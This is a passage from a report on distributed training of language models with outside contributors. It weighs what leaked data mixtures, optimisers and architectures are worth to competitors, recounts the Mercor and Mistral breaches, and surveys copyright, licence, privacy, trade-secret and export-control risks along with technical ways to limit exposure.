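Finding a good data mixture takes far more work than copying one. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained 512 tiny models to predict which proportions would suit a model with a billion weights, while a competitor who copies the result needs only a short list of percentages. But those percentages were chosen for particular sources, and a competitor whose synthetic text or code is better or worse may need different ones. Copied percentages are even less useful when the categories are private. *CLIMB* (Diao, Yang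 and colleagues, 2025) mixes web pages that an algorithm has clustered by meaning, so its proportions are useless without the clusters. Tuning the *CLIMB* mixture for social science gave a 5 per cent improvement over random sampling.

Changing only the data at the end of training has produced large gains in experiments. In *Does Your Data Spark Joy?* (2024), Blakeney, Paul and colleagues trained models with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens and raised the share of specialised sources in the last part of the run. Compared with a constant mixture, this raised scores by up to 6.9 points on MMLU, 8.3 on school mathematics problems and 6.2 on a programming test.

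The benefit of an annealing recipe may shrink as models grow, so one that leaks from a small run could be of little use to a competitor training a large model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that annealing on the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks improved the 8-billion-weight model's results by 24 per cent on one and 6.4 per cent on the other, but that the improvement for the 405-billion-weight model was negligible.

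### Architecture and settings

New optimisers are often said to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten separately tuned optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. The best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. On a small model, correcting only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe could make training twice as fast. Some of the reported advantage of new optimisers therefore came from comparing them with a badly tuned AdamW.

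*Muon Is Scalable for LLM Training* (Moonshot AI, 2025) reports a more positive result, with the optimiser Muon about twice as efficient as AdamW. The two results leave it unclear how much the choice of optimiser matters for very large models. Muon is public, so a competitor who heard from a contributor that a private run used it would learn only that another developer had found it worthwhile.

Architecture changes can bring larger gains. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a mixture of experts with an ordinary model of 6.1 billion weights, both trained on the same trillion tokens. The mixture of experts used 0.85 billion weights per token and matched the ordinary model's performance with less than a seventh of the compute.

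| Choice | Compared with | Gain in compute | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best optimiser at 1.2 billion weights (Wen and colleagues) | Well-tuned AdamW | 1.1-fold | 0.6 months |
| Muon (Moonshot AI) | AdamW | 2-fold | 4.6 months |
| Data mixture (Xie and colleagues) | Default proportions | 2.6-fold | 6.4 months |
| Private synthetic text (DatologyAI) | Public synthetic text | Up to 2.7-fold | 6.7 months |
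| Mixture of experts (Tian and colleagues) | Ordinary model | 7-fold | 13 months |

The gains in the table have different baselines, so they can't be multiplied together. The largest gain comes from mixtures of experts, which would be worth the least as a secret because they have been in common use for years.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this pattern is general. An earlier estimate put the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations one at a time from small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Counting other innovations from the literature brought the total to under a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from the switch from older recurrent networks to transformers, whose advantage grows with scale.

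Most changes to a model's design are worth little to a competitor, but a very few are worth an enormous amount. A contributor to an ordinary training run would probably find nothing of value in the layer dimensions. If a developer trained an unpublished successor to the transformer on outside machines, the few hundred lines of client code that implement it could be worth more than all the training text.

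### How developers treat this knowledge

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. Anthropic therefore regards even an outside evaluator's account of its progress as useful to competitors. The redactions don't show what kind of knowledge Anthropic values most, since the missing evidence could concern data, architecture or how its researchers use AI.

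In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. If that is right, much of a leading developer's advantage is information that a competitor could copy, rather than hardware. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers find new methods by running experiments, which require compute, so a competitor with a leaked recipe but little compute would catch up and then fall behind again.

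Meta described Llama 3's architecture and many of its settings in detail but did not release the training data. A competitor can often read a model's settings in this way but can't get its training text. Withholding the data may suggest that developers consider it their most valuable asset, but it doesn't prove this, because legal risk gives them another reason to withhold it.

### The Mercor breach

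Mercor pays doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers, including the kind of reinforcement learning material that a contributor would receive in a distributed run. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes how attackers reached the company. A hacking group called TeamPCP compromised a security scanner and used it to steal the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to AI services. On 27 March 2026 the group published two altered versions of LiteLLM, which were available for about 40 minutes and collected passwords and access keys from the machines that ran them.

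Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. A second group, Lapsus$, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. There were unconfirmed reports that the data included customers' datasets and details of their projects, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). The samples Lapsus$ released appeared to contain Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

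Based on court filings and the hackers' own claims, The Next Web lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. These make up roughly all of the four terabytes, and the list includes no customer datasets. Source code and messages could still contain instructions to contractors or descriptions of what a customer had ordered. The Next Web writes that the breach "may have exposed" criteria for selecting data, labelling protocols and training strategies.

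Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Meta evidently took the risk seriously, but the suspension doesn't show that it lost any secrets, because a customer that had lost nothing would also stop sending material to a supplier whose systems might still be unsafe.

Meta had not resumed the work by July, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), an article based largely on reporting by The Information. Mercor still had revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, about 91 per cent of it from companies that build foundation models. By November, a new funding round had valued Mercor at $20 billion, twice its value before the breach, according to EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026). Most customers evidently kept buying,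 perhaps because they concluded that they had lost little or because they had no good alternative.

Australian police arrested two men aged 21 and 23 in August. According to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026), prosecutors allege they were core members of TeamPCP, which police say compromised more than a thousand organisations.

### The dispute over Mercor's Chinese clients

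A supplier that works for several developers can also spread knowledge without a breach, because it learns what each one orders. In December 2026 the founders of two competing suppliers, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, summarises the dispute from a Forbes article. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company had Chinese clients but said they brought in less than 1 per cent of its revenue, and denied helping anyone to copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

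One per cent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year would be about $6 million. The whole trade is much larger. The six biggest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Mercor wants more of this business and plans to open an office in Asia next year, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

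The sales are therefore not in dispute. The claim that the Chinese clients received something belonging to OpenAI or Anthropic is still an allegation, made by companies that compete with Mercor for the same customers. It is harder to rule out that a supplier could use what it learned from one client about which kinds of task improve a model to write new tasks for another, without passing on any files.

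### The Mistral code

In May 2026 TeamPCP offered to sell about 450 code repositories from the French AI developer Mistral for $25,000, and threatened to release them for free if nobody bought them within a week. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the group described the five gigabytes of files as code for training, fine-tuning, benchmarking and running models.

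Mistral confirmed that the attackers had accessed a code management system, but said they had not reached its core repositories or research environments. Its notice, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), mentions one affected developer device and no impact on the company's wider infrastructure. The sellers posted no samples. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* lists some of the advertised repository names. "mistral-finetune-internal" and "finetuning-feedback" suggest training code, while "website-v3" and "pfizer-rfp-2025" suggest a website and a sales proposal.

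A new advertisement for Mistral's source code appeared on a criminal forum on 17 September. Baba Aissa (2026) reported the next day in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* that Mistral denied any intrusion. Amir (2026) noted in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that the code on sale closely resembled the May leak. If it was the same code, the advertisement suggests that it was still circulating four months after the leak.

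The asking price of $25,000 is about what the founder of the failed cryptocurrency company got for its code. The price is weak evidence of the code's value to another AI developer, because the sellers had not proved that the files were genuine, a respectable company could not openly buy them, and anyone willing to wait a week might have got them for free. The low price is also consistent with the simplest explanation, that the archive held few valuable secrets.

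None of these reports names a competitor that gained from Mercor's or Mistral's material. That is only weak evidence that none did, because a developer using stolen methods would hide it, and gains from a better data mixture would look like ordinary progress to outsiders. A dishonest contributor would be in a stronger position than these sellers. It would not need to break in, and it would know that the shards were genuine because it had used them to train the developer's model.

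### The case that disclosure costs little

A leak from contributors gives a competitor only the difference between the private recipe and the best public one, because the competitor can already start from any public recipe. The recipes for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B are public, and Microsoft published a detailed report on its model MAI-Thinking-1. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, went further with Olmo 3 in 2025 by releasing the data, code and intermediate versions of the model for every stage, from pretraining on about 6 trillion tokens, through a later stage on 100 billion higher-quality tokens, to the final reinforcement learning.

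Competitors can also learn about a training recipe by hiring a rival's researchers, who know which settings worked and, unlike contributors, why they worked. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Scale AI sued Mercor and a former executive who had moved there. Scale alleged that the executive had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents. These included strategies for a large customer, so the case is evidence that companies worry about staff moves, but not that such moves spread training recipes.

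Methods also age quickly. At a sixfold improvement per year, average progress over 42 days, the length of the INTELLECT-1 run, is

6^(42/365) = 1.23

or 23 per cent. A contributor who discovered a 10 per cent gain on the first day would find that the field as a whole had moved further than that before the run ended. The security company CrowdSec (2026) made a similar point about its own software after private code from May leaked. It said that most of the code had changed significantly in the four months since, and that its service depends on a large network of users, which code alone can't reproduce. CrowdSec had every reason to play down the leak, and it doesn't develop AI models, but the reasoning carries over to training code.

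A configuration file leaves out most of what its developers know, including the failed experiments behind each setting. The settings also depend on one another. Covenant-72B's outer learning rate of 0.65 suited a particular number of peers, compression method and point in the run. A competitor who copied it into a different system could do worse than with a standard value, and would not know which setting to change.

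These arguments are strong for architecture and settings, weaker for the mixture, and weakest for the text itself. A contributor can see the mixture's sources as well as its proportions, and can apply what they learn to similar public text. A competitor can train on a copied file without knowing how it was made, and published recipes don't help a competitor who lacks the data. Text also stays useful longer than code. News goes out of date, but a good explanation of calculus remains useful for years.

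### Which items lose most

Expert-written tasks with their graders, and private text for the annealing phase, lose the most value when contributors can read them. They are expensive to make. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the experts it hires, or roughly $410 million in the first half of 2026. The tasks and text also take up little space, so a single contributor could copy all of them that it can reach. Covenant-72B's whole annealing set is 57 gigabytes, and a list of reinforcement learning tasks may be much smaller. Tasks lose value as models improve enough to solve them every time, but they stay useful to competitors with weaker models, who are also the most likely to want them.

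Filtered web text is the next most valuable. A competitor could assemble a similar collection from public pages, so the developer mainly loses the filter, which a competitor may be able to imitate from a day's worth of shards. Any licensed or otherwise private source in the collection ranks with the annealing data because it has no public version.

The mixture and curriculum are worth less by themselves. The measured gains range from almost nothing to 2.6-fold, depending mostly on how bad the competitor's own mixture was. The mixture and curriculum are also the hardest to protect, because one round of shuffled data is enough to estimate the main proportions. A developer who has to let contributors read the text should assume that they will learn the mixture too.

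Ordinary layer sizes and optimiser settings are worth the least to a competitor, because good values are already public and a tuned alternative to AdamW may save only 9 per cent of the compute. An unpublished architecture with a large advantage would be worth more. Keeping the rest of the weights hidden would not protect it, because the code for one stage could be enough to show how it works.

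## Copyright, licences, privacy and trade secrets when data go to strangers

A developer that trains in its own data centre controls every copy of the training text, but a coordinator that sends out shards creates copies on machines it doesn't own. Sending out these copies can infringe copyright, breach a data licence or privacy law, and end the developer's trade secret protection. Export rules may also apply to the training code.

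### Copyright

In the United States, a copyright owner has separate rights to reproduce a work and to distribute copies to the public. A node that downloads a shard makes a new copy on its disk. Tokenising the text doesn't avoid this, because the tokens can be converted back into text. The coordinator may also be distributing copies, especially in an open run that any member of the public can join.

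Developers usually rely on fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. They can treat one company's copying as several uses and judge each separately, so a ruling that training is fair use may not cover the copies on contributors' machines.

#### Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic bought and scanned millions of print books, and downloaded millions more from pirate sites. In *Order on Fair Use* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use. Judge William Alsup added that any copies reasonably required for training had the same transformative purpose. This is probably a coordinator's best argument for sending copyrighted text to contributors, since a node that holds the whole model can't train without text.

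Alsup accepted the scanned books on narrower grounds, because each scan replaced a print copy that Anthropic had bought and then destroyed, and there was no evidence that Anthropic had shared the scans outside the company. He contrasted this with the music-sharing service Napster, whose users made more copies and passed them to outsiders. The U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, also gives the lack of redistribution as the reason. A developer that lawfully buys and scans a book therefore can't rely on this part of the ruling when it sends the text to 20 nodes.

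The order leaves some room for contractors. Alsup noted that Anthropic "or its vendors" cut up and scanned the books, and he didn't treat the vendors' work as sharing outside the company. A compute provider with a signed contract looks more like one of those vendors than an anonymous node does, but the court did not have to decide when giving copies to a third party counts as outside sharing.

Alsup refused to excuse the pirated library copies, which Anthropic had kept in a permanent collection whether or not it used them for training. A coordinator that builds shards from pirated books would face the same problem before any node downloaded them. Anthropic's lawyers accepted that fair use would not excuse piracy if someone kept the copies for other purposes, and a contributor who saves shards after the run is doing something similar.

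The case has since settled, and in July 2026 the court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) confirmed that Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books before costs and fees. The authors gave up their claims over past copying of the listed books, but kept any claims about the model's outputs or about Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. In September their lawyers, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, wrote in a *Status Report* (2026) that the only appeals concerned legal fees and that they expected to send the first payments, of about $2,204 per book, by 15 November.

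These sums give a rough idea of the risk in a single shard. A shard of 100 million tokens could hold about 850 novels. The usual minimum for statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss, is $750 per work:

850 × $750 = $637,500

850 × $3,000 = $2,550,000

The second figure uses the settlement's rate. Statutory damages are available only for works registered in time. They depend on the number of works, so sending the same novel to more nodes doesn't automatically increase them. A contributor can be liable for its own copy even if it didn't know what the shard contained, but a court can reduce the award to $200 per work if the contributor had no reason to suspect infringement.

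#### Kadrey v. Meta

Kadrey v. Meta is a closer comparison, because it concerns copies that a developer allegedly passed to strangers. Meta downloaded books from pirate libraries with BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users normally upload pieces of a file while they download it. In its *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint* (2026), the same California court separates three claims:

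| Claim | What the authors accuse Meta of | Status | Closest equivalent in distributed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Copying books to train its Llama models | Meta won against the named authors in June 2025 | A node copies a shard to train on it |
| Distribution | Uploading books to other BitTorrent users | Undecided | The coordinator sends shards to nodes |
| Contributory infringement | Helping those users to infringe | Undecided; added in March 2026 | A contributor misuses a shard that the coordinator supplied |

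Meta won on training because the plaintiffs' lawyers produced no meaningful evidence of harm to the market for the books. Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that Meta did not win on the ground that such copying "actually is fair use". Better-prepared plaintiffs could therefore win on similar facts.

The two judges also treated downloading differently. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Chhabria considered Meta's downloads together with the training they were for, whereas Alsup considered Anthropic's library separately. Chhabria's approach would help a contributor who downloads a shard, trains on it and deletes it. Under Alsup's approach, the coordinator would probably have to justify the contributors' copies separately from the training.

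Under either approach, a coordinator is in one respect in a weaker position than Anthropic or Meta, because contributors receive the text itself. It helped Anthropic that its software stopped infringing text from reaching users, and it helped Meta that Llama did not reproduce a meaningful amount of the authors' books. A contributor who can decode a novel from a shard has no need to buy it, which is the kind of market harm that copyright law most clearly recognises.

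Meta answers the distribution claim by arguing that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, because BitTorrent is designed so that users upload to each other. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that publishers in related cases tried to disprove this by asking how other AI developers had set up their BitTorrent software. A magistrate judge refused the request in September 2026, partly because the publishers' experts could test the software themselves.

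A coordinator could make a stronger version of Meta's argument, because its contributors need the text to train its model, while other BitTorrent users took the books for their own purposes. But a coordinator sends shards deliberately, whereas Meta describes its uploads as a side effect. A court may also doubt that sending the text was necessary if the coordinator could have trained the model without giving contributors readable text.

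BitTorrent also sends files in small pieces, so it can be hard to prove that Meta passed on a whole book. It would be clear that whole works were passed on if a coordinator sent out shards of complete documents. If the coordinator shuffles sequences of 2,048 tokens, each node gets scattered excerpts of about 1,500 words. Each contributor then receives less of any one work, but that may not be enough to make the copying fair. In Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had used about 300 words from a 200,000-word memoir, though the memoir was still unpublished and the words were among its most important.

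The distribution claim will remain open into 2027. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026) lists the hearing on whether the judge can decide the remaining claims without a trial for 25 February 2027. The authors suing Meta have also asked for permission to appeal the earlier ruling, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

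Lawsuits can also extend to copies on private computers. Van der Sar reports in *Ex-Meta Researcher Torrented Pirated Books Dataset* that a former Meta researcher admitted downloading The Pile, which includes pirated books. He kept it on his personal computer and deleted it more than two years after leaving Meta. Meta says he may have downloaded it for himself or another employer. Authors suing Meta now plan to ask how many copies the company had and where they came from. In a run like Covenant-72B, which had at least 70 participants, lawyers could ask each participant the same questions and demand their records.

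#### When training itself is not fair use

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that built a legal search tool. Ross had used material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first from a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use.

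Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for holding that copyright protects the headnotes. The decision doesn't directly contradict the California rulings, because Ross's tool competed with Westlaw and did not write new text. But it means that a developer who trains a model that competes directly with its source may have no fair use defence for its own copies, let alone for its contributors' copies.

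In the European Union, the 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market allows text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out. But this exception covers reproducing works, not making them available to the public. It also requires lawful access, and the miner may keep copies only as long as the mining needs them. A contributor in Germany would therefore need lawful access of its own, and storing the works in an open bucket could count as making them available to the public.

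### Data licences

A developer that has paid for text doesn't need fair use for anything its licence allows. If the licence doesn't mention contractors, whether it covers contributors depends on how a court reads it. In Great Minds v. FedEx Office (2018), a publisher released teaching materials under a licence for non-commercial use, and school districts paid FedEx to print them. The Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the districts could hire a copy shop to do what the licence let them do themselves.

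A coordinator could argue that its nodes do the same job as the copy shop. The comparison works best for firms that follow the coordinator's instructions and keep nothing. It is weak for an anonymous contributor who can keep the text, and it doesn't help if the licence limits who may hold a copy.

Some public licences limit who may have access to the data. The agreement for ClueWeb09, a collection of web pages that Carnegie Mellon University distributes for research, lets an organisation give access only to people working under its control, who must each sign an individual agreement. The organisation would breach this condition as soon as an anonymous node downloaded a shard.

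The terms of The Stack, a large public collection of source code, are looser. Anyone may host or share the collection if they include its terms and require recipients to accept them. Users must also update to newer versions, which leave out code whose authors have asked for its removal. A coordinator could show the terms to contributors when they join, but it couldn't check whether those who had left the run still had the old shards.

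Commercial licences are mostly private and differ from one deal to the next. An open run would have trouble with these common types of clause:

| Clause | Typical requirement | Problem with an anonymous node |
|---|---|---|
| Sublicensing | Only the licensee and approved contractors may hold the data | The first download is a breach |
| Storage location | The data stay in certain countries or facilities | The coordinator may not know where the node is |
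| Security | The licensee controls access and allows inspections | The node's owner can read everything, and nobody can inspect the machine |
| Deletion | The licensee deletes all copies when the licence ends and certifies that it has done so | The coordinator can't truthfully certify this |

Open licences can cause the opposite problem by forbidding restrictions on sharing. The Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, which covers much web text and many datasets, lets anyone share a work but not add terms that restrict what recipients may do with it. A coordinator that sends out such text under a confidentiality agreement may therefore breach the licence, unless the agreement exempts that text.

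### Privacy

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects any information about an identifiable person, including information already published on the web. It therefore covers the names, email addresses and personal stories in ordinary web text, even after they are converted to token numbers.

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A contributor who runs the coordinator's software on assigned shards fits the description of a processor, but if it copies the shards for its own purposes, it becomes a controller and would need its own legal basis for using the data.

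Article 28 allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance. The two must have a binding contract, under which the processor agrees to:

- follow documented instructions
- keep the data confidential and secure
- get permission before passing them to another processor
- delete or return them at the end
- allow audits

The contract can be electronic, so a coordinator could put it in a sign-up form. The required guarantees are harder to obtain, because a coordinator that knows only a cryptocurrency address can't judge whether its owner will keep data secure, and can't audit the owner's machine without knowing where it is. Fines for breaching Article 28 can reach €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

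#### Contributors outside the EU

Sending personal data outside the European Economic Area requires a further legal basis. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. For other countries, controllers usually sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses. Since the Court of Justice's Schrems II ruling in 2020, they must also check whether the recipient's government could override those clauses.

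The standard clauses require the recipient's name, address, contact details and a description of its security measures. A coordinator can collect these from 30 known compute providers but not from people who join anonymously. Blocking foreign internet addresses would help only partly, because contributors can hide their location with a virtual private network. Unlawful transfers carry the higher level of fines, up to €20 million or 4 per cent of revenue.

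#### Deleting text from contributors' disks

If someone has the right to have their data erased, the controller must erase the data and tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless notifying them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A coordinator that assigns data from a random seed can recalculate which nodes were sent a given document. But it may have no record of nodes that downloaded more than their assignment, or of copies that one contributor passed to another.

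The client software can delete its own files when it receives a deletion request, but it can't find a copy that the machine's owner made on another disk. The coordinator then has only its contract to rely on, and suing an unknown person in an unknown country is rarely practical. Removing personal data before making the shards is safer.

#### Activations and gradients

A node that receives only activations may also hold personal data. In EDPS v SRB (2025), the Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. In experiments, Dai and colleagues recovered email addresses and other personal details from activations. If a contributor could do the same with ordinary equipment, it would be hard to argue that it has no reasonable means of identification.

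### Trade secrets

A developer can also have rights in the information it sends out. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out, provided the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive sets nearly the same test. It protects information that is not generally known or readily accessible in the relevant field and has commercial value because it is secret, provided the holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

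A filtered dataset, a data mixture or an unpublished architecture can qualify as a trade secret. A particular selection of web pages can be secret even if every page in it is public.

In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the US Supreme Court said that a trade secret's owner loses its property right by disclosing the secret to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, and objected when a new law let the agency use and disclose them. Monsanto had a claim only for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality for information marked as a trade secret. A developer that wants to keep its training data a trade secret therefore needs contributors to accept a duty of confidentiality before it sends them any of the data.

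#### Whether click-through terms are enough

US courts generally enforce terms that users have clearly seen and clicked to accept, so a sign-up form can create a duty of confidence. But the form may not count as a reasonable measure to protect a trade secret. A court would also look at how many people received the information, whether the developer knew who they were, and what else it did to protect the secret. A form that accepts any name from anyone, including a competitor's employee, is weak evidence of an effort to keep the information secret. Signed agreements with a few known firms are much stronger evidence, and companies normally use them to share secrets with suppliers.

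The terms should also forbid reverse engineering, because US and EU law both allow someone to learn a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully. Without such a term, a contributor who runs a profiler on the client to learn the model's layer sizes may be doing nothing wrong.

Even a valid contract can't restore secrecy once information has spread. Someone reverse-engineered the film industry's DVD encryption, although licence terms forbade it, and the details became public. In DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner (2004), a California appeals court found that the information had probably stopped being a secret before the trial court banned its publication, because many websites had already copied it. A developer whose secrets have leaked can still sue the contributor who broke the agreement, if it can identify them.

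#### Sending each node a fragment

A developer might try to protect a trade secret by giving each contributor only a small part of it, and Compulife Software v. Newman (2020) gives this approach some support. Anyone could look up individual life insurance quotes on Compulife's website, but competitors used a program to collect millions from its database. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that taking so many wasn't automatically lawful just because individual quotes were public. By the same reasoning, a contributor's access to one shard doesn't entitle it to collect the whole dataset through false identities.

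But splitting the data into fragments doesn't protect everything equally, since a contributor running a single node can learn almost all of the data mixture or the design of a new type of layer. And if none of the contributors has a duty of confidence, the developer has disclosed every part of the dataset to someone who is free to publish it. Splitting the data therefore works better alongside confidentiality agreements than in place of them.

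### Export rules

US export rules cover certain technology and source code as well as goods. Sending controlled technology abroad is an export, and so is releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States (a "deemed export"). An open run could do both without the coordinator knowing. Even if a developer's code is on no control list and can go freely to most countries, the rules can forbid sending it to embargoed countries or to certain listed companies and people. A coordinator that doesn't identify its contributors can't check whether these bans apply to any of them.

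The rules exempt published technology and software, meaning material available to the public without restrictions on further sharing. This covers a fully open run, but a private run can't easily use the exemption because the confidentiality terms that help preserve a trade secret restrict further sharing.

China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne (2026), in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The draft also does not cover foreign users who only reach a model through a website, app or API. A contributor who receives training code gets more access than this, so a Chinese developer that sent unpublished code for a listed technology to nodes abroad could fall under the controls.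 Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

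## Ways to send contributors less and to trace leaks

Noise, shuffled activations, secure aggregation, differential privacy and obfuscated code make it harder for contributors to learn from material they already hold. A coordinator can also change what it sends them, or mark each copy to trace leaks. Other options are secure hardware, computation on encrypted data and vetted providers.

### Dividing the run by sensitivity

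The simplest approach is to give contributors only the stages of training whose data the developer is willing to expose. Contributors train on public web text, and the developer does the annealing and fine-tuning on its own machines.

Covenant-72B shows that such a split is feasible, since Lidin and colleagues did its 14.8-billion-token fine-tuning offline, although they don't give secrecy as a reason. They ran the annealing phase on peers' machines, but doing both phases in-house would not have taken much hardware. At 11.8 million tokens per peer per round,

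(14.2 billion + 14.8 billion) / 11.8 million ≈ 2,460 rounds

At about 21 minutes per round, a single peer with eight GPUs would have needed 36 days, and ten such machines would have needed less than four. The two phases made up 2.6 per cent of the model's training tokens.

Contributors to a run divided this way never receive the annealing text or the fine-tuning tasks, but they still see the filtered web text, the architecture and the settings of the main phase. If each node holds the whole model, each contributor also keeps the weights from before annealing and can finish the training with other data.

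The split is less useful for private text that the model needs throughout pretraining. It also doesn't suit reinforcement learning, where contributors must have the valuable tasks in order to generate attempts at them.

### Keeping both ends of the pipeline

In a pipeline, the coordinator can keep the table of token vectors, the output layer and the loss calculation on its own machines. Contributors then receive activations and gradients but no tokens, and don't need the tokeniser. Covenant-72B's dimensions can be used to estimate roughly what computing resources this takes for a model of about 70 billion weights.

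Looking up token vectors takes almost no arithmetic. The output layer has 2.15 billion weights, and the 80 layers between the two ends have 68.45 billion. The coordinator's share of the arithmetic is therefore about

2.15 / (2.15 + 68.45) = 3.0 per cent

Training on 1.1 trillion tokens would take one Covenant-72B peer about 1,360 days, and the average of 16.9 peers about 80 days. The coordinator's part is three per cent of that work, or 41 days for one peer, so a single machine with eight GPUs could do it and be idle for about half of the 80 days. The two tables, their gradients and AdamW's averages would need 69 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

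Bandwidth is a bigger problem. For every token, the coordinator sends out two vectors of 8,192 numbers, the token's activation at the start and the gradient of the loss at the end. It also receives two, the final activation and the gradient for the token table. At two bytes per number, that is 32,768 bytes in each direction. To finish in 80 days, the run must process about 158,000 tokens a second:

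| Compression | Traffic in each direction |
|---|---|
| None | 41 gigabits per second |
| 64-fold, as in Orion-100B | 0.65 gigabits per second |
| 100-fold, as in Node-0 | 0.41 gigabits per second |

A fast business connection could carry the compressed traffic. But the published version of the 100-fold method, subspace compression, requires the receiving node to have the token numbers, which would reveal the text again. A learned compressor like Orion-100B's doesn't have this drawback.

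These figures assume that outside stages send their results directly to one another. If trainers carry the activations instead, as in Node-0, the coordinator can keep the map of the pipeline private by running all the trainers itself. Trainers need only ordinary processors, according to Snewin, but with 16 outside stages the coordinator would carry 16 times the traffic, or about 10 gigabits per second each way at 64-fold compression.

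Contributors could still try to recover text from the activations, and the returning gradients may help them. If uᵥ is the output table's vector for vocabulary entry v, and pᵥ is the probability the model gave to that entry, the gradient with respect to the final activation is

Σ pᵥ·uᵥ − u_correct

When the model is unsure, the second term makes up much of the result, so positions with the same correct token should receive similar gradients. A contributor at the last outside stage might be able to group these positions by gradient and treat the groups as a substitution cipher. This follows from the formula, but none of the inversion experiments described earlier tested it. The coordinator can make the pattern less clear by also running some of the last layers itself, and each extra layer adds 1.2 per cent of the model's arithmetic to the coordinator's share.

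### Leaving data with their owners

When data owners can't send their data to the coordinator, they can train on their own machines and send back only weights, as in federated learning.

#### Federated pretraining

*From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes how three US nuclear-security laboratories, Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos, continued the pretraining of Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion weights. For the tests, they divided recent scientific papers evenly among the three sites. They have since used the system on classified machines to train models on proprietary data. The sites exchange only weights, and each copy of a 70-billion-weight model takes about 130 gigabytes. The paper gives this as the size at 32-bit precision, but it matches the size at 16-bit precision.

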